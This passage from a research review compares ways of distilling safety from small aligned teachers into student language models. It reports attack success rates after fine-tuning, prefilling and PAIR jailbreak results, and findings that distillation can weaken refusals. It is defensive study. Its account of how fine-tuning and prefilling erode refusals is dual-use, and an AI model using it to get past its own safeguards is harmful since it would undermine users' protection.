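$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

The teacher only supplies the target at each point the student reaches, including points in the middle of a harmful passage that the teacher would never have generated. Unlike methods that match a small model's log-ratio, this loss doesn't use a model from before alignment, so the student learns the teacher's own probabilities.

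To protect the student's general ability, they combined this loss (weight 0.7) with ordinary training on chat data (weight 0.3). The chat data include two standard safety datasets, so every student also received ordinary safety training. When they dropped the chat-data training for the 3-billion-parameter student, later fine-tuning raised the ASR by 13.5 percentage points instead of 9.9.

The formula assumes that both models split text into the same tokens, which is true of SmolLM2 but not of the two larger students, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B. For example, the teacher's tokenizer keeps "ammonium" whole, while Llama's splits it into "ammon" and "ium". Shang and colleagues used GOLD, which groups tokens that cover the same stretch of text and multiplies the probabilities within each group. For tokens that exist in both vocabularies, it compares the two models' probabilities directly using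 the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence. It sorts the probabilities of the remaining tokens from largest to smallest and compares them rank by rank.

An older method, ULD, pairs the teacher's and student's tokens by position, then sorts each model's probabilities and compares them by rank. This loses the link between each probability and its token, which safety training needs. If the teacher refuses with probability 0.9 and the student continues a harmful answer with probability 0.9, their sorted lists can be identical, and the distillation loss is then zero.

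### Durability after harmless fine-tuning

Each model then had one pass of fine-tuning on GSM8K, which contains nothing harmful. The table gives the ASR averaged over four sets of harmful requests, and accuracy averaged over four tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths, for the 1.7-billion-parameter student:

| Training | ASR before fine-tuning | ASR after fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
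| ordinary safety training, no distillation | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.00% |
| on-policy distillation, teacher with ordinary safety training | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.12% |
| off-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.51% |
| on-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.20% |
| SafeLM itself, after ordinary safety training | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.42% |

All five models look safe before fine-tuning. Afterwards, only the student that learned from SafeLM on text the student itself wrote is clearly safer than one with no distillation, and it has lost none of its general ability.

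Distilling from the teacher with ordinary safety training didn't make the student's safety more durable, as one would expect if the teacher's own safety wasn't durable. The student was already learning ordinary refusals from the chat data, so the teacher's predictions probably added little. How the teacher was trained for safety therefore matters, and a student can't get more safety from distillation than its teacher has.

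The off-policy result is harder to interpret because Shang and colleagues changed two things at once. They used training texts generated by the teacher, and they reversed the direction of the KL divergence, from $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)$ to $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi)$. The choice of text probably caused most of the damage, because a safe teacher's text seldom includes the mistakes that the student needs to correct, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

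For the larger students, the comparison is between ordinary safety training and on-policy distillation from SafeLM:

| Student | Training | ASR before fine-tuning | ASR after fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | ordinary safety training | 0.55% | 18.74% | 51.29% |
| | distillation with ULD | 1.05% | 23.58% | 49.12% |
| | distillation with GOLD | 1.70% | 11.57% | 51.10% |
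| Llama-3-8B | ordinary safety training | 0.47% | 16.66% | 52.08% |
| | distillation with GOLD | 0.44% | 11.86% | 54.51% |

A teacher with 1.7 billion parameters made the safety of a student nearly five times its size more durable on average, without lowering the student's accuracy. But larger students benefited less. Distillation cut the attack success rate after fine-tuning by 64% at 1.7 billion parameters, 38% at 3 billion and 29% at 8 billion. The two larger students also come from a different model family and use a different tokenizer, so size may not explain the smaller benefit.

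The average for the 8-billion-parameter student depends heavily on one benchmark, TDC, where the ASR after fine-tuning was 28% with ordinary safety training and 10% with distillation. The TDC percentages are all consistent with a set of 50 requests, so the difference would be nine answers. The distilled student did worse on JailbreakBench, at 18% against 15%, and slightly better on the other two sets. Without TDC, the averages would be 12.5% with distillation and 12.9% with ordinary safety training. For the two smaller students, distillation still has a clearly lower average when TDC is left out (4.2% against 12.2%, and 11.4% against 15.7%). The evidence for transfer to a larger model is therefore fairly good at 3 billion parameters and weak at 8 billion.

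Harmful fine-tuning data erased the distilled student's advantage. Shang and colleagues replaced part of the GSM8K data with harmful questions and answers, then tested the 1.7-billion-parameter models on 500 similar questions. With no harmful data, the ASR was 21.4% for the distilled student and 38.4% for the model with ordinary safety training. With 10% harmful data, the rates were 51.0% and 57.4%, and from 20% upwards they were about the same. SafeLM's ASR was only 23.2% at the 20% level, so much of its durability did not pass to the student. The constraint on the first tokens is meant for this kind of data.

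The teacher's safety also transferred to a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which was trained on SafeLM's text-only corrections and ordinary image safety data. After fine-tuning on science questions, its attack success rate (ASR) on harmful image prompts rose from 0% to 8.8%, compared with 33.3% for a version without the distillation.

### How close this comes to a test of recovery

All these attack success rates come from answers the models began themselves, so they measure how well refusals survive later training, not whether a model can recover after a harmful start. Earlier results suggested that harmless fine-tuning can remove most of a model's ability to recover while leaving its direct refusals mostly intact.

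Shang and colleagues came closest to testing recovery by measuring how likely the trained models were to write harmful words partway through harmful text. They had the original SmolLM2 complete harmful openings from Maini and colleagues' test. Wherever it wrote certain harmful words, they checked how likely the trained models were to write the same words. On-policy distillation lowered these probabilities almost as much as safety pretraining did. Off-policy distillation lowered them much less, and ordinary safety training hardly lowered them at all.

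This suggests that the on-policy student learned something about what to do once harmful text has begun. The evidence is limited, though. The comparison shows only five words, and choosing them because both SafeLM and the on-policy student suppressed them strongly favours the method. Suppressing particular harmful words also isn't the same as recovering, as Kumar and colleagues' results showed.

One example from the training run is consistent with this. When asked for tools to collect email addresses from websites, the student at step 250 began with "I'm sorry" but then gave information about popular tools. By step 500, it refused throughout its response. The opening changed before the rest of the response, as one would hope if the teacher's corrections reach beyond the first words, but this is only one request.

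The loss itself makes recovery harder to learn than necessary. For the 1.7-billion-parameter student, Shang and colleagues compared only the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position. As with Direct-OPD, those tokens may not include the first word of a refusal deep inside a harmful answer.

Comparing the whole vocabulary would help less than one might think, because of the direction of the KL divergence. The push that a training step gives to the logit of a token $v$ is

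$$p(v)-\pi(v)\quad\text{for } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi),$$

$$\pi(v)\left[\log\frac{p(v)}{\pi(v)}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)\right]\quad\text{for } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p).$$

Suppose that at some point in the text the teacher refuses with probability 0.95 and otherwise continues, while the student refuses with probability one in a million. The first version pushes the student toward refusing with a strength of 0.95. The second, which Shang and colleagues used on the student's own text, pushes with a strength of about 0.000017, because it scales the push by the student's probability of refusing. If the student already refuses one time in a thousand, the second version's push is about 0.01, which is small but might be enough over many steps. The Jensen–Shannon divergence that GOLD uses for the larger students has the same weakness.

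Based on the formulas, the best combination for passing on recovery seems to be text that the student wrote, or harmful starts inserted into it, and the KL divergence weighted by the teacher's probabilities. Shang and colleagues did not try this combination.

### Where a safety teacher's signal lies

Other work from 2026 measured where in an answer a safety teacher differs from its student. The teacher was the same model as the student, made safer by an instruction or by changing its activations. These experiments provide no direct evidence about transfer between model sizes, but they use nearly the same loss.

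Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, gave a frozen copy of Qwen3-0.6B an instruction to refuse harmful requests. They compared its predictions with the original model's along 500 harmful answers the original had written. The divergence was highest in the first 10 tokens and had faded by about the thirtieth. It was also high at particular tokens, such as "Sure", "Here" and the symbols that begin a formatted title, wherever they occurred.

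Qi and colleagues found this pattern in ordinary aligned models. When the teacher is only the same model with a safety instruction, the student learns mostly from the opening of the teacher's responses and little from what follows.

Even so, the student did well in a prefilling test. Fu and colleagues trained reasoning models on the teacher's corrections to their own answers, and compared them with models trained on a fixed set of safe answers that they had written earlier under a refusal instruction. These are the average success rates of prefilling attacks on 159 harmful requests:

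| Model | Original | Fixed safe answers | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.2% | 5.7% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-distilled 1.5B | 53.2% | 14.3% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-distilled 8B | 26.6% | 8.2% | 0.4% |

On-policy distillation can produce a model that withstands a harmful start, at least when teacher and student are the same size. The attack works near the beginning of the response, where the teacher's signal is strongest, and the result can't be extended to harmful starts of hundreds of tokens. Against the rewording attack PAIR, on-policy distillation did worse than the fixed answers on three of the five models.

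Stronger teachers produced less harmful students on all three models that Fu and colleagues tried. They measured strength by how often each candidate instruction turned an unsafe answer into a safe one, and the rates for the three instructions they trained with ranged from 9% to 78%.

Whereas that measure starts from the request, *EOPSA*'s teacher rescue rate starts from a harmful answer in progress. The student writes the first part of an answer, the teacher continues it, and a judge decides whether the whole answer is safe. The rate is the share of answers judged safe, and it falls steeply as the student's part gets longer. Training therefore began with answers of at most 128 tokens and moved to 1,024 once the rate at that length had passed 75%, at step 50.

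The teacher never changed, so the rescue rate rose because the student was writing safer openings. If the rate were measured on a fixed set of harmful openings, it would be a prefilling test of the teacher. A developer could run this test on a small aligned model before distilling from it, to learn how far into an answer the model's corrections can be trusted.

A fixed training length can be too short or too long. On Qwen3-1.7B, training on the first 32 tokens of each answer gave an average defence rate of 80.3%. The rate rose to 85.1% with 512 tokens but fell to 82.8% with 1,024, because the teacher's corrections late in the answer did harm, much as the small models' late log-ratios did in Feng and colleagues' maths experiments.

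The signal is sparse as well as early. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the total divergence, and seven in ten of those were unrelated to safety, consisting of punctuation, function words and phrasing differences caused by the refusal instruction. *EOPSA* keeps only the positions where the teacher's most likely token shifts the answer towards refusing ("But" where the student would write "The"), weighing the request ("check" instead of "make") or naming a risk. This left about seven tokens per answer, compared with roughly 800 for Fu and colleagues' method. On Qwen3-1.7B, the defence rate rose from 88.7% to 91.2%, and refusals of harmless requests fell from 10.6% to 6.2%.

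A small teacher from another family presumably differs in style from its student even more than a model differs from itself with an instruction added. Much of what the larger Llama students learned from SafeLM may therefore have been its writing style. Filtering the tokens in this way might help the students learn more of SafeLM's safety from the same amount of training.

Li, An and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind TOSS, went further in *SafeSteer* and restricted the loss to 50 tokens of the vocabulary. Their teacher is the student with its refusal direction added to the activations at every position, which makes it refuse everything. To choose the 50 safety tokens, they had the teacher refuse harmless requests and, at each step, gave one vote to each of the 200 tokens whose probability the added direction had raised most. They kept the 50 tokens with the most votes.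 Training on 100 harmful requests cut the average ASR of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 4.6% to 1.5% with no loss of general ability. The average ASR of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%.

The selected tokens depend on how much of each refusal Li and colleagues examined. When they looked at only the first token, the method selected openers such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", and when they looked at the first seven, it selected words such as "illegal" and "harmful", which give the reason for refusing. They describe this as a step towards deep alignment. That seems too generous, because those words come from answers that were refusals from the start, and none of their safety tests began the answer with harmful text.

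A failed variant is more informative about depth. When Li and colleagues collected votes along the unchanged model's answers instead of the teacher's refusals, the safety tokens for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were mostly line breaks. Training on them raised its ASR on JailbreakBench from 1% to 75%. They attribute the failure to the model's shallow alignment. A simpler explanation is that the requests were harmless, so the unchanged model was answering them normally, and partway through a normal answer even a teacher built to refuse everything mainly favoured a new paragraph. Either way, a teacher can be safe when it writes the whole answer but provide no useful training signal for an answer already under way.

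### Distillation that weakens refusals

Two other studies from 2026 found that distillation left students less safe than before. In February, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, had OpenAI's o1-mini answer about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. (This is not one of the Zhang teams from earlier sections.) They trained three aligned students to reproduce the answers, then tested them on 3,150 other prompts, some in languages missing from the training data:

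| Model | Jailbreak success before | Jailbreak success after |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (teacher) | 3.1% | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% |

Over several runs, the increases for Gemma and Qwen persisted, but Llama's was not statistically significant. All three students also got worse at maths.

The answers may have caused some of the damage. A judge model classed 57% of them as plain refusals and 33% as borderline, such as careful discussions of sensitive subjects. A large model can handle such requests safely, but a small one may mainly learn from these answers to engage. When Zhang and colleagues removed the borderline answers, the damage shrank or reversed. They also suggest, without testing this, that students amplify the teacher's weaknesses.

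In September, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, used only harmless data. Three larger aligned models each taught a smaller aligned model from the same family, on about 15,000 ordinary instructions. Half of the loss came from the written answers and half from the teacher's probabilities. The table gives the ASR for each student on the benchmark where standard distillation did the most damage:

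| Student | Benchmark | Before | Trained on the answers alone | Distilled | Distilled without chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

Training on the teacher's probabilities reduced Gemma's and Qwen's safety no more than ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers. Only Llama lost more safety through distillation. An aligned teacher offers no protection here because it never refuses the harmless requests, so its probabilities contain no refusals for the student to copy.

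The last column shows results for students trained without the special tokens that mark the user's and the assistant's turns. Budathoki and colleagues restored those tokens for testing, and these students kept more of their safety than those trained with standard distillation. Their refusal direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 with the original, compared with 0.53 to 0.75 after standard distillation. This fits the finding behind Any-Depth Alignment that refusals are tied to the assistant header. Training on thousands of helpful answers placed directly after that header could weaken the tie, while training on the same answers without the header would mostly preserve it. The students also learned less of the task without the tokens, which may explain part of the difference.

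Training on a teacher's text doesn't always make a student less safe. Shang and colleagues' off-policy student had an attack success rate of only 0.31% before fine-tuning, though it had little safety training to lose and its data included ordinary refusals throughout. A strong model that a developer wants to improve by distillation will usually be aligned already, as these smaller students were. Its training data therefore need to include harmful requests as well as harmless ones, and testing its refusals before and after distillation would show whether the small teacher had strengthened or weakened its safety.
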